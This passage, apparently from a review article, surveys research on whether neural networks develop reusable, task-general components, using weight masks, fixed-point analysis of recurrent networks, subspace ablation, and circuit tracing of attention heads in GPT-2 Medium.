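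The low overlap could also mean that the method cannot detect sharing. To check, the researchers took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers received the same input whichever pair was used. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. This also shows that the network could have used one shared adder if its input and output weights had matched, but ordinary training did not find such weights.

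### Digits, commands and photographs

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks for which it could reuse its existing layers. Every task used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order, so a new first layer could undo the scrambling and pass the digits to the later layers. After each task, the researchers froze the weights in that task's mask, reinitialized the unused weights, and trained these together with the next task's mask. They always reset the first layer so that it had room to learn the new unscrambling.

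Training had no particular tendency to reuse old weights, even though the later layers could be reused completely. Each task shared less than 20 percent of its weights with earlier tasks as long as free weights remained. Sharing rose as layers filled up, beginning with the output layer. It also rose considerably when the researchers set the initial keep probability to 0.88 for old weights and 0.27 for new ones.

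They next used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into moves, here JUMP JUMP. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all the commands, then trained masks on restricted sets. In one, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. A network that has learned general rules should need no further weights for "jump twice", because "walk twice" already requires the rule for repeating. But the masked networks did badly on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the JUMP move.

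Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations rather than reusable rules. However, a network with a single routine for repeating could also produce these results. It would still need connections that carry "jump" to that routine, and mask training would delete them because the restricted commands never use them. Their test on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems, leaves similar uncertainty. Masks trained on easy problems in sorting, differentiation and three other topics lost accuracy on hard problems of the same kind, although the same rules apply to both.

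For image classifiers, they trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and further masks that each left out one class. They kept the connections to the omitted class's output unit, so any loss of accuracy had to come from earlier layers. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60 percent. In the much deeper ResNet-110, it fell by almost 100 percent for some classes but only slightly for others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, whose photographs also tend to have blue backgrounds.

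These losses are much more specific than those from disabling weight clusters in similar classifiers, which are spread fairly evenly over the classes. But mask training may exaggerate them. If the training images contain no airplanes, every "airplane" answer is an error, so deleting weights that favor this answer reduces the training error, even when those weights also help slightly with other classes.

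### Why networks might not reuse parts

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing. To use one adder twice, a network must bring different numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different places. In an ordinary network, only the weights can route data, and they also transform it. Learning two routes that deliver numbers in the same format may be harder than learning addition twice. The check with copied weights fits this explanation, since matching the routes by hand was enough for one adder to add both pairs.

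Attention solves only part of the problem. A transformer can use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, because each layer applies the same weights at every position in the text. But computing a × b × c requires the result of the first multiplication before the second can start, so the second must take place in a later layer, which has different weights. A planner that called itself on smaller problems would face the same limit within one pass.

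Kumar and colleagues' *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is a broader claim about duplicated functions. The double-addition networks support the "fractured" half of it, because they contain the same function twice. They are not very entangled, since deleting one copy barely harms the other. The LSTM that both added and multiplied looks more entangled.

In Kumar and colleagues' conventionally trained skull network, the two sides of the picture became symmetrical only at the output layer, after 12 layers of processing. Changing one weight distorted the whole picture, whereas changing a single weight in the network that people had bred could, for instance, open and close the mouth. The disorder remained in an analysis of combinations of neurons, which could have revealed orderly features that individual neurons did not show.

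Their explanation is the order of learning. Ancestors of the bred network produced symmetrical shapes long before one produced a skull, so later features could build on the symmetry. A language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has good arithmetic to reuse. But order cannot be the whole explanation, because the network with the scrambled digits finished one task before it began the next and still developed mostly new parts.

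For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite internal analyses in which models often did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, such as rules for numbers in a certain range, rather than one general algorithm. They also cite evidence based only on the models' answers. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in three out of three. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums. But a single adder would fail in the same way if it received the number of chickens in an unsuitable format. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its training could have either merged the procedures or just improved each of them. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might lead a network to unify its pieces.

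### Separate parts for the steps of one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reached a more favorable result with a similar method in *Break It Down*. They call a network structurally compositional if it solves a compound task using separate, removable subnetworks for its steps. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images and must find the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside another and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. The network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately or learn a template for the combination.

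The researchers trained networks on the compound task and then trained a mask on "inside" alone. If "inside" has its own subnetwork, that subnetwork should do better on images where only "inside" matters than on images where only "touching" matters. When that subnetwork is deleted, the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" images. The researchers tested two image classifiers on three compound tasks. They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on sentences in which two words had to agree in number.

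In the main statistical analysis, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own step in all 16 combinations of network and step, but the deletion effect was significant in only eight. ResNet-50, for example, appeared to detect touching with a small, removable subnetwork, but its ability to judge the number of shapes was spread more widely. BERT-Small separated the steps more consistently when it had first been pretrained on text, while pretraining vision networks on images gave no clear benefit.

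This is compatible with the double-addition result, because Lepori and colleagues tested specialization, not reuse. Their networks process each of the four images with the same layers, so one "inside" detector is used for all four by design, and there is no second task that might lead training to duplicate it. Lepori and colleagues also looked for individual steps, whereas Csordás and colleagues trained their SCAN masks on sets of complete commands and never looked for a general "repeat" subnetwork. A network might well have such a subnetwork without being able to apply it to every verb.

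For each trained network and step, the researchers tried 24 settings for mask training. Among the settings that produced an accurate subnetwork, they chose the one with the largest selective deletion effect on validation data. They then measured the effect on separate test data, which prevents a purely accidental success, but selecting settings this way still favors the most modular result the method can produce.

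### Masks that create functions

All of this evidence faces the objection that a mask may create a function instead of revealing one. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks on untrained networks with random weights. One masked network correctly classified 95.3 percent of handwritten digits, and another correctly classified 65.4 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs. Guessing would give 10 percent on either task. Rescaling the kept weights and replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign raised the score on digits to 98.0 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for ordinary training of the weights. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a kind of training. Their method of random keep-or-delete decisions was very similar to the one Csordás and colleagues later used.

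Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found an accurate subnetwork in a large image classifier without training its weights. They gave each random weight a trainable score and kept the 30 percent of weights with the highest scores. The subnetwork classified 73.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the subnetwork.

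Their explanation relies on the number of possible subnetworks. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability q of matching a good trained network, the probability that none of S subnetworks matches is roughly (1 − q)ˢ, which approaches zero as S grows. A network with only 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, or about 10³⁰¹.

A masked network that performs its subtask perfectly is poor evidence that the original network contained a separate part for that subtask. Low overlap between two masks is also doubtful evidence of separate parts, since each mask might select different spare weights that together perform addition.

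The deletion results address much of the objection. If a mask had built its adder from unrelated weights, deleting them should have no special effect on that addition in the original network. But after the deletion, the LSTM scored 2 percent on the targeted addition and 100 percent on the other, which is hard to explain unless the deleted weights served the targeted addition.

Lepori and colleagues tested this by repeating their procedure on random networks. Some masks there also produced a subnetwork that performed one step and not the other. Deleting the subnetwork, however, reduced the random ResNet-50 to chance on everything and often produced the opposite of the expected pattern in the random BERT-Small. This supports treating deletion as the informative test, though three of the six results for trained ResNet-50 networks did not differ significantly from those for random ones. The comparison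 was also slightly uneven, because the random networks used the settings that had worked best for the trained ones.

As another control, Csordás and colleagues masked roughly half of a network's layers and left the rest untouched. If the mask had created a new function, the masked half should not work with the original computation in the other half. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on double addition with its early layers masked, although a smaller network on the same task passed. The researchers suspect that the large network combined several parallel routes to each sum and that the mask cut some of them halfway, which is consistent with the spare routes found in the deletion experiment. The evidence for duplicated addition still holds, but the exact borders of each "adder" depend partly on the mask.

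Repeating the mask training gives similar masks, with an average Jaccard overlap of 93 percent in a small image classifier. That rules out masks that are mostly noise, but mask training could also be repeatable if it created functions rather than finding ones already in the network.

### Masks for language models

*Bigram Subnetworks (2025)* applies learned masks to language models with up to about a billion parameters to find subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone. About 10 million weights were enough to reproduce these predictions, even in the largest model, where they make up roughly 1 percent of the total. Such predictions could help with almost any text, so the subnetwork is a plausible task-general component, though a very simple one. A mask that works in isolation shows only that its weights are sufficient, so the study adds ablations and an analysis of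 how the subnetworks work.

Other recent studies produce masks differently. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) stretches random samples to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips them at 0 and 1, so that many weights are completely on or off during training. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) does not train masks, so there is no training process that could assemble a new function. In networks with 194,700 weights, it deletes each weight individually, records the effect, and keeps the most important quarter of each weight matrix. Two random masks of this size would have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.14. The method is likely to miss the redundancy that Csordás and colleagues found, because a weight with a working backup will seem unimportant.

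*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring the output to survive the removal of unnecessary parts in any combination, including partial removal. A mask shows only what happens when all the supposedly unnecessary weights are removed together, and the half-masked networks add one intermediate case. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their method against combinations chosen to do the most damage and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part is a simple pattern across a whole weight matrix rather than an individual weight, and the parts add up to the original matrix. In attention layers, most parts spanned several heads.

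Functions that share individual weights or neurons may still be separable using combinations of them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested this on the activity inside GPT-2 XL, looking for separate dimensions for syntax and meaning. Its two main separation scores were 0.33 and 0.16 when each dimension was a single neuron, and rose to 0.85 and 0.67 when the method could rotate the axes so that each dimension was a combination of neurons. This result concerns activity, not weights, but it suggests caution about the LSTM that both added and multiplied. Its operations looked entangled when weights were examined individually, but a method that could combine weights might have separated them.

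## Recurrent networks trained on many small tasks

Recurrent networks trained on many small tasks provide a clean test of reuse because the experimenter builds the tasks from a short list of operations and knows which operations they share. Most of the tasks come from animal experiments. In a typical trial, the network receives a direction, such as 90 degrees on a circle, and must respond with a direction once its "fixation" input switches off. The correct response is the same direction in *pro* tasks and the opposite direction in *anti* tasks. Memory versions remove the stimulus before the response, so the network has to store the direction. Decision tasks present two stimuli, and the network must report the stronger one.

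All the tasks use the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs. Another input, the *rule input*, has one unit per task. The unit for the current task stays at 1 throughout the trial and the others stay at 0, so the same stimulus can require different responses in different tasks. This design makes sharing easier than in the double-addition experiment, where each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs, because an operation that two tasks need can receive its data in the same format and send its result to the same place. A recurrent network also applies the same weights at every time step, so one component can work early in one task and late in another.

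### Clusters of units

Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 such tasks, mixed at random. For each unit they computed its *task variance*, the variance of its noise-free activity across all the stimuli of one task. A unit that responds the same way to every stimulus in a task has a task variance of zero, and its activity carries no information about the stimulus in that task. They divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest one and grouped units with similar profiles.

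In one example network, the units formed about 15 clusters, most of which were active in tasks that shared a component. One cluster specialized in anti tasks, for instance, and another was active when the network compared two stimuli, whether or not a delay separated them. Disabling ("lesioning") a cluster reduced performance mainly on the tasks in which it was active.

To compare two tasks, A and B, the researchers calculated each unit's *fractional task variance* from its two task variances:

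FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

One measure compares how much a unit's activity varies in task A and in task B. It is 1 for a unit that varies only in A, −1 for one that varies only in B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. In two of the decision tasks, stimuli appear in two modalities, which could represent motion and color, and the network must ignore one modality. When the measure was used to compare these two tasks, most units had values near 1, −1 or 0. Lesioning the units near 1 ruined performance on the first task and left the other tasks intact, and lesioning those near −1 did the same to the second task. Lesioning the units near 0 damaged performance on all five decision tasks.

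The weights fit these results. The two private groups inhibit each other and both excite the shared group, so a separate selection stage for each modality feeds a common decision stage. Task variance alone could not have shown this arrangement because, like overlap, it does not measure what a unit does in each task.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the network could perform a task when given a combination of other tasks' rule inputs. Subtracting the "pro" rule input from the "memory pro" rule input should leave an instruction to store the direction. They added this difference to the "anti" rule input by setting the anti and memory-pro units to 1 and the pro unit to −1, and the network performed the memory-anti task well. Other combinations of these units failed. The same arithmetic worked for decisions that involved a delay and an irrelevant modality, but not for tasks about whether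 two stimuli match, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between its tasks.

How units were divided among tasks also depended on the order of training. When the network learned tasks one after another, with a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks, most units took part about equally in the two tasks that required ignoring one modality, and few units served only one of them. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks looked more like this mixed pattern.

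### Fixed points in a memory task

Lesions identify a cluster that matters but do not explain how it works. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the mechanism in networks trained on 15 tasks of the same kind. Without noise, the activity of their networks follows the equation

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

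Here h lists the activity of all units, u lists the inputs, τ sets how fast the activity changes, W_rec and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, and b is a constant. The function σ is usually *softplus*, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive.

A *fixed point* is a state h at which the right-hand side is zero, so the activity stays where it is. A fixed point is stable if the activity returns to it after a small push and unstable if the activity moves away. The inputs change only a few times in a trial, and between changes the network has one set of fixed points, which largely determine where its activity goes.

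A network can store a direction if its stable fixed points form a ring. For a simple example, take a state with distance r from the center and angle θ, which changes according to

dr/dt = −r(r − ½)(r − 1) and dθ/dt = 0.

A state that starts at r = 0.7 moves outward to r = 1 and keeps its angle, while one that starts at r = 0.2 falls back to the center. The circle at r = 1 is a *ring attractor*, which means that nearby states move toward it but don't drift around it, so their angle is kept as a memory.

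Driscoll and colleagues found an approximate ring attractor of this kind in a network trained only on the memory-pro task. A trial has four phases:

| Phase | Inputs that are on | What the activity does |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Rule, fixation | Settles at a fixed point in the center of the ring |
| Stimulus | Rule, fixation, stimulus | Moves outward to a fixed point that depends on the direction |
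| Memory | Rule, fixation | Settles on the ring and keeps the direction |
| Response | Rule | Stays on the ring, which has turned so that the outputs can read it |

The context and memory phases have the same inputs, so they have the same fixed points. Activity ends up in different states in the two phases because it starts from different states. During the memory phase, the ring lies in dimensions of activity that don't affect the output, so the network can store a direction without responding. When the fixation input switches off, the ring rotates toward dimensions that affect the output.

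To check whether the memory and response phases use the same ring, the researchers changed the inputs from those of one phase to those of the other in steps of 5 percent and located the fixed points at each step. The ring was present at every step and moved smoothly, so they counted it as the same ring in both phases.

### What a second task reuses

The researchers then trained a network on both memory-pro and memory-anti and gradually changed the rule input from one task to the other. During the stimulus phase, the network has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The rule input shifts the unstable point, so the same stimulus sends the activity to one side in the pro task and to the other side in the anti task. Both tasks then store the direction of the response on the same ring, and differ only in how the activity gets there.

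Driscoll and colleagues use the term *dynamical motif* for a recurring pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that performs one computation. In the networks trained on all 15 tasks, several tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring of fixed points. Two tasks that required remembering only a category (which half of the circle the stimulus was in) shared two stable fixed points, one for each category.

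Not everything in a network was shared across tasks. One pair consisted of an anti task with a delayed response and a pro task with an immediate one. As the rule input was changed from one task to the other, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly, and the activity in the two tasks occupied mostly different directions. Three other tasks had phases unlike those of any other task. The analysis therefore does not find shared structure between every pair of tasks in a network.

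The method gives better evidence for sharing than for separation, because the researchers followed only a straight path between two rule inputs, and a different path might connect fixed points that seem unrelated. They also chose tasks whose inputs stay constant within each phase, which suits fixed-point analysis. Tasks that involve rhythmic movements or continuous tracking may need other tools.

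The effects of lesioning clusters of units agreed with the motifs. Disabling one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In the memory-pro task, the lesion barely changed the stimulus phase but kept the ring from turning toward the outputs in the response phase. Disabling a cluster for anti stimuli left the fixed points of pro tasks almost unchanged. Components shared across tasks should produce this pattern. The match between clusters and motifs is approximate. The cutoff between clusters was arbitrary, and the researchers merged neighboring clusters for two of their six example lesions.

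Networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise still shared motifs across tasks, which is evidence against limited capacity as the reason for sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks are modular because the tasks are modular, though the training method may contribute.

### Learning from earlier motifs

If motifs are reusable, a network that already has the right ones should need little training for a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except memory-anti, froze all the weights, and then trained only the new rule input, one number per unit. The networks learned memory-anti, and they could not forget the earlier tasks because none of the old weights changed.

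The researchers repeated this with smaller sets of earlier tasks, using five networks for each set:

| Earlier training | Motifs available | Learning of memory-anti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti response, memory ring | Fast |
| Delayed anti and memory-pro | Anti response, memory ring | About as fast and as good |
| Delayed pro and memory-pro | Memory ring only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Significantly slower, or failed |

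Two well-chosen tasks were therefore about as useful as 14. The networks without an anti motif developed a new response to the stimulus, using only the new rule input, and still stored the result on the old ring. The two parts of the task are separable enough for a network to reuse one and replace the other.

When the researchers left out other tasks in turn, nearly all of those tasks benefited from earlier training. Two matching tasks whose motifs no other task used never performed as well as they did when all the weights were trained.

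### Modules that single units do not reveal

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the number of clusters depended mostly on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or a similar function that can grow without limit had more than five clusters. With tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a version of it that sets negative values to zero, about 80 percent of the networks had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

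Driscoll and colleagues nevertheless found shared motifs in tanh networks. They suggest that motifs that might interfere need to lie at right angles, and that this forces them onto different units only if activity cannot be negative. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use both units, yet they are at right angles because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Without negative values, the products cannot cancel, so two patterns at right angles cannot share an active unit. This cannot be the full explanation, because the non-negative version of tanh also produced few clusters.

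*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026) tested this idea by ablation. The researchers trained networks of 256 units on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. They then learned a matrix that converts the 256 activities into new coordinates, divided into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. Each task's block had to contain enough information on its own for a simple readout to solve that task. Such a block is a *subspace*, a set of directions that can each involve many units. To test a block, they ran the original network and, at every time step, set that block to zero and converted the remaining coordinates back into unit activities.

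Their score is the *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max(0, min(D_A, D_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

D_A is the loss of accuracy on A after removing A's block, and C_A is the accidental loss on B. D_B and C_B are the corresponding losses for B's block. If removing A's block lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on A and 10 on B, and removing B's block lowers it by 50 on B and 5 on A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

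The first pair was an anti task and a task of deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks have no main operation in common. Each of the other pairs combined the decision task with a version of it that adds a delay or an irrelevant modality.

| Task pair | Permitted blocks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti and decision | Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Anti and decision | Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
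| Anti and decision | Any directions, within limits on stretching | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Decision with and without delay | Any directions, best setting | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Decision with and without irrelevant modality | Any directions, best setting | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In the tanh network, individual units showed no module for either task, and even a search for the best assignment of units reached only 0.08. Directions across many units separated the tasks fairly well, so whether this network counts as modular depends on the basis, the set of directions used to describe its activity.

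A method this flexible might create modules rather than find them, just as a weight mask can create a function. The researchers tested this on ten tanh networks that judged either motion or color. The index was 0.26 for the learned directions, 0.0009 for random directions with the same amount of stretching, and 0.01 for directions trained on shuffled answers. In the same networks, one direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Methods that only read information out of activity can therefore pick out directions that have little effect on performance.

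The failures in the last two rows are consistent with either reuse or tangled circuits, because the index is high only when tasks are separated. Reuse could explain them because a decision with a delay should still need the circuitry for an ordinary decision. A direct test of reuse would be to search for a subspace whose removal impairs both decision tasks but not the anti task.

### Recombining extracted parts

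Driscoll and colleagues relied on training to put existing parts of a network to a new use, whereas in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, also from October 2026, the researchers connected the parts by hand. Their main networks were not recurrent and had no rule input. These networks had three hidden layers of 300 units, received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and computed a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) simultaneously, with separate outputs for the last seven bits of each answer. The researchers extracted one subnetwork per operation from each trained network by deleting weights one at a time.

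They then rebuilt a(a + b) in two ways without further training. In the first, they fed a and the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork. In the second, they computed a² and ab separately and fed both into the addition subnetwork. With the two stronger sparsity penalties they showed, both methods matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b).

Accuracy is measured per bit, so it can be much higher than the share of complete answers that are correct. The weakest full network got 78 percent of the bits right on this task, compared with about 57 percent for always answering zero. If errors in different bits were independent, only about 18 percent of that network's complete answers would be correct.

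The experimenters also rounded each intermediate answer to clean bits and routed it to the right inputs themselves, which an ordinary network would have to learn to do. The extracted parts can be reused, but the study did not test whether the full network reuses the same adder for its own a(a + b) output.

Sparsity made these subnetworks smaller and more selective. The researchers penalized the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded ones to zero. They then scored each important weight from 0 (serves all five operations equally) to 1 (serves only one). In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with a moderate one. The first block stayed much less specialized, so operations shared more of the early processing. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely removes them, produced larger and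 less selective subnetworks. Recombination also worked in networks trained without any penalty, so the subnetworks did not need sparsity to be usable.

*Growing Brains* trained a recurrent network on tasks with common subtasks, using brain-inspired modular training, Liu and colleagues' method of penalizing long connections. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* found that learning several tasks made recurrent networks more modular than learning one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Introducing the tasks gradually had the largest effect. This seems to conflict with the mixed units that Yang and colleagues saw after sequential training, though the two studies used different training methods and may have measured different kinds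 of modularity.

Sharing does not require scarcity, since Driscoll and colleagues found it in large networks. Sparsity affects how compact and selective the parts are, and the choice of basis affects whether an analyst can see them.

### How far this applies to large models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce task-general components. They do not measure how often this happens in language models, where tasks come in many formats and nobody has a complete list of the operations involved. A transformer also cannot return to an earlier layer within one pass, whereas a recurrent network can return to the same ring.

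Small networks also differ from language models in receiving an explicit task signal. A language model has to work out the task from its text, although function vectors may then play a role similar to that signal. Small networks do not always depend on the signal, however. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyzed 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping directions for four of the tasks, and the signal that distinguished those tasks became mostly redundant. The fifth task presented its options one after another and needed working memory. The networks used nearly separate directions for it and still relied on the signal.

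The lesson about choosing a basis probably transfers best to language models, where single neurons are also often poor units of analysis. The language-model part of the subspace study tested whether sentences with similar grammar or meaning lay close together in the relevant subspace. This showed that the information was separable, but this part of the study did not use ablation to test whether the model used it separately.

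Fixed-point analysis would be much harder to scale. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) applied a more automatic method, which measures how changes in input affect learning, to a network trained on 15 of these tasks. The method located changes between the memory and response phases, but showing that tasks share a motif would still have required analyzing each task separately.

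The shared motifs also perform simple operations, such as storing a direction, choosing the relevant input or assigning a category, so they are little evidence that the networks use a general planner rather than shallow routines. None of the tasks requires a network to generate several plans and compare them.

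## Attention heads that serve more than one task

The best-studied shared parts of language models are about as simple as the motifs in recurrent networks. The simplest is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes the model more likely to output "Lovelace".

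Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how two attention heads in different layers complete a repeated pair of tokens, such as "Ada Lovelace". First, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" also holds the information that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", an *induction head* attends to the position holding this information and copies the token there. This works for any pair of tokens, so the heads implement a small algorithm rather than a list of memorized pairs.

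To identify induction heads, researchers show a model meaningless text that repeats. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice in a row and gives each head the score

I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1.

Here N is 1,000 and a(i, j) is the share of attention that the head at position i gives to position j. The current token first appeared at position i − N, so the token that followed it is at position i − N + 1. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1.

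Some heads that pass this kind of test also do tasks that require more than matching exact words. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the next word's counterpart in another language. Another head handled labeled word pairs. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same month-and-animal pattern, and not to "grey bird". It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest how one head can serve several tasks with the same matching and copying operation, while earlier layers determine whether it matches exact words or meanings.

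It is less clear how much models depend on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five clearest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit that models get from repetition. In GPT-2 Medium it removed only 4.7 percent, because other heads compensated. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested 19 tasks, each demonstrated in the prompt with a few solved examples. Disabling many induction heads lowered performance, but disabling the heads that carry function vectors lowered it more.

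### Path patching

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a whole circuit can serve two tasks. Their first task was *indirect object identification*. For example, after "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and "Robert gave a ring to", the model should produce "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

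They used *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. If replacing a head's activity changes the answer, the head may have affected the output directly, or it may have changed a later head that did. Path patching tells these apart. It needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as one in which Matthew gives the ring and the answer is "Robert". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and record all activations.
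2. Do the same with the second prompt.
3. Run the second prompt again, but give one head, the sender, its activity from the first prompt. Hold all later heads at their recorded values except one, the receiver, which recomputes its activity.
4. Run the second prompt once more with the receiver's new activity inserted, and measure how far the scores of the two answers move.

The receiver can also be the model's output, so Merullo and colleagues worked backward from there, first finding the heads that affect the output, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They could also limit the test to a head's *query*, which determines where it attends, or its *value*, which determines what it passes on. They let the MLP blocks recompute throughout, so a path between two heads may run through an MLP.

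### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

The second task was *Colored Objects*. After one solved example, the prompt describes a table with "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and ends with the question "What color is the pencil?" The two tasks differ in grammar and answers, but both require the model to select one of several words in the prompt and copy it. In the table of both circuits, a label such as 12.3 means head 3 in layer 12.

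| Step | Indirect object | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads match the second "Robert" to the first | Mostly the same heads match the second "pencil" to the first |
| Guide the copying | Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) turn the mover heads away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7, 12.15) turn the mover heads toward "blue" |
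| Copy | Mover heads (such as 15.14 and 16.15) copy "Matthew" | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue" |
| Suppress | A negative mover head (19.1) lowers the score of "Robert" | Head 19.1 has almost no effect |

A mover head raises the score of whatever token it attends to, so the second step determines the answer. To check the role of the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, close to chance for three colors. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from these layers left accuracy at about 50 percent.

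The researchers then kept the most important 2 percent of heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four more heads belonged only to the first task's circuit (the inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three belonged only to the second's (the content gatherers). The Jaccard overlap was therefore 25 of 32, or 78 percent. Two random sets of the same sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads, an overlap of 4 percent.

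Random sets are a lenient comparison because many heads in the last third of GPT-2 Medium contribute to copying and could appear in any circuit that copies. The researchers therefore traced a circuit they expected to be different, the one for the *greater-than* task. In this task, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Attention heads carry the "32" to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks in the later layers do most of the comparing. Of the 18 components in this circuit, three also belong to the indirect-object circuit and four to the Colored Objects circuit, which gives Jaccard overlaps of about 0.07 and 0.10. The shared components carry the earlier number, and the components that compare the numbers are in neither of the other circuits.

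A circuit for naming capital cities is an intermediate case, with four of its 16 components appearing in both original circuits. All four are mover heads. In the capital-cities circuit, MLP blocks build up information at the position of, for example, "France", and heads then extract "Paris" from it.

### Changing four heads

A high overlap can come from tangled computations as easily as from a shared component, as the imaginary network with the adders showed. Merullo and colleagues could test for a shared component because GPT-2 Medium was bad at Colored Objects. It always chose one of the three colors on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is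 idle.

If these four heads can do the same job for colors as for names, directing them at the wrong colors should repair the circuit. The researchers made each head divide its attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 percent, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1 percent.

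The accuracy alone proves little, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The effect on the mover heads is much more informative, because the researchers did not change those heads directly. Their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7 percent on average, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The heads that had mattered most as movers tended to change most (a rank correlation of 0.69). These changes match what the indirect-object circuit predicts, so the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works the same way with colors as with names. Measuring the overlap between the two circuits could not have shown this, and the four heads were among the seven that the circuits did not share.

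The model contained inhibition heads that would have helped, but it did not use them properly. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns may reach these heads too late, since the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. This resembles the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues described. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a recurrent model might use the inhibition heads on a second pass.

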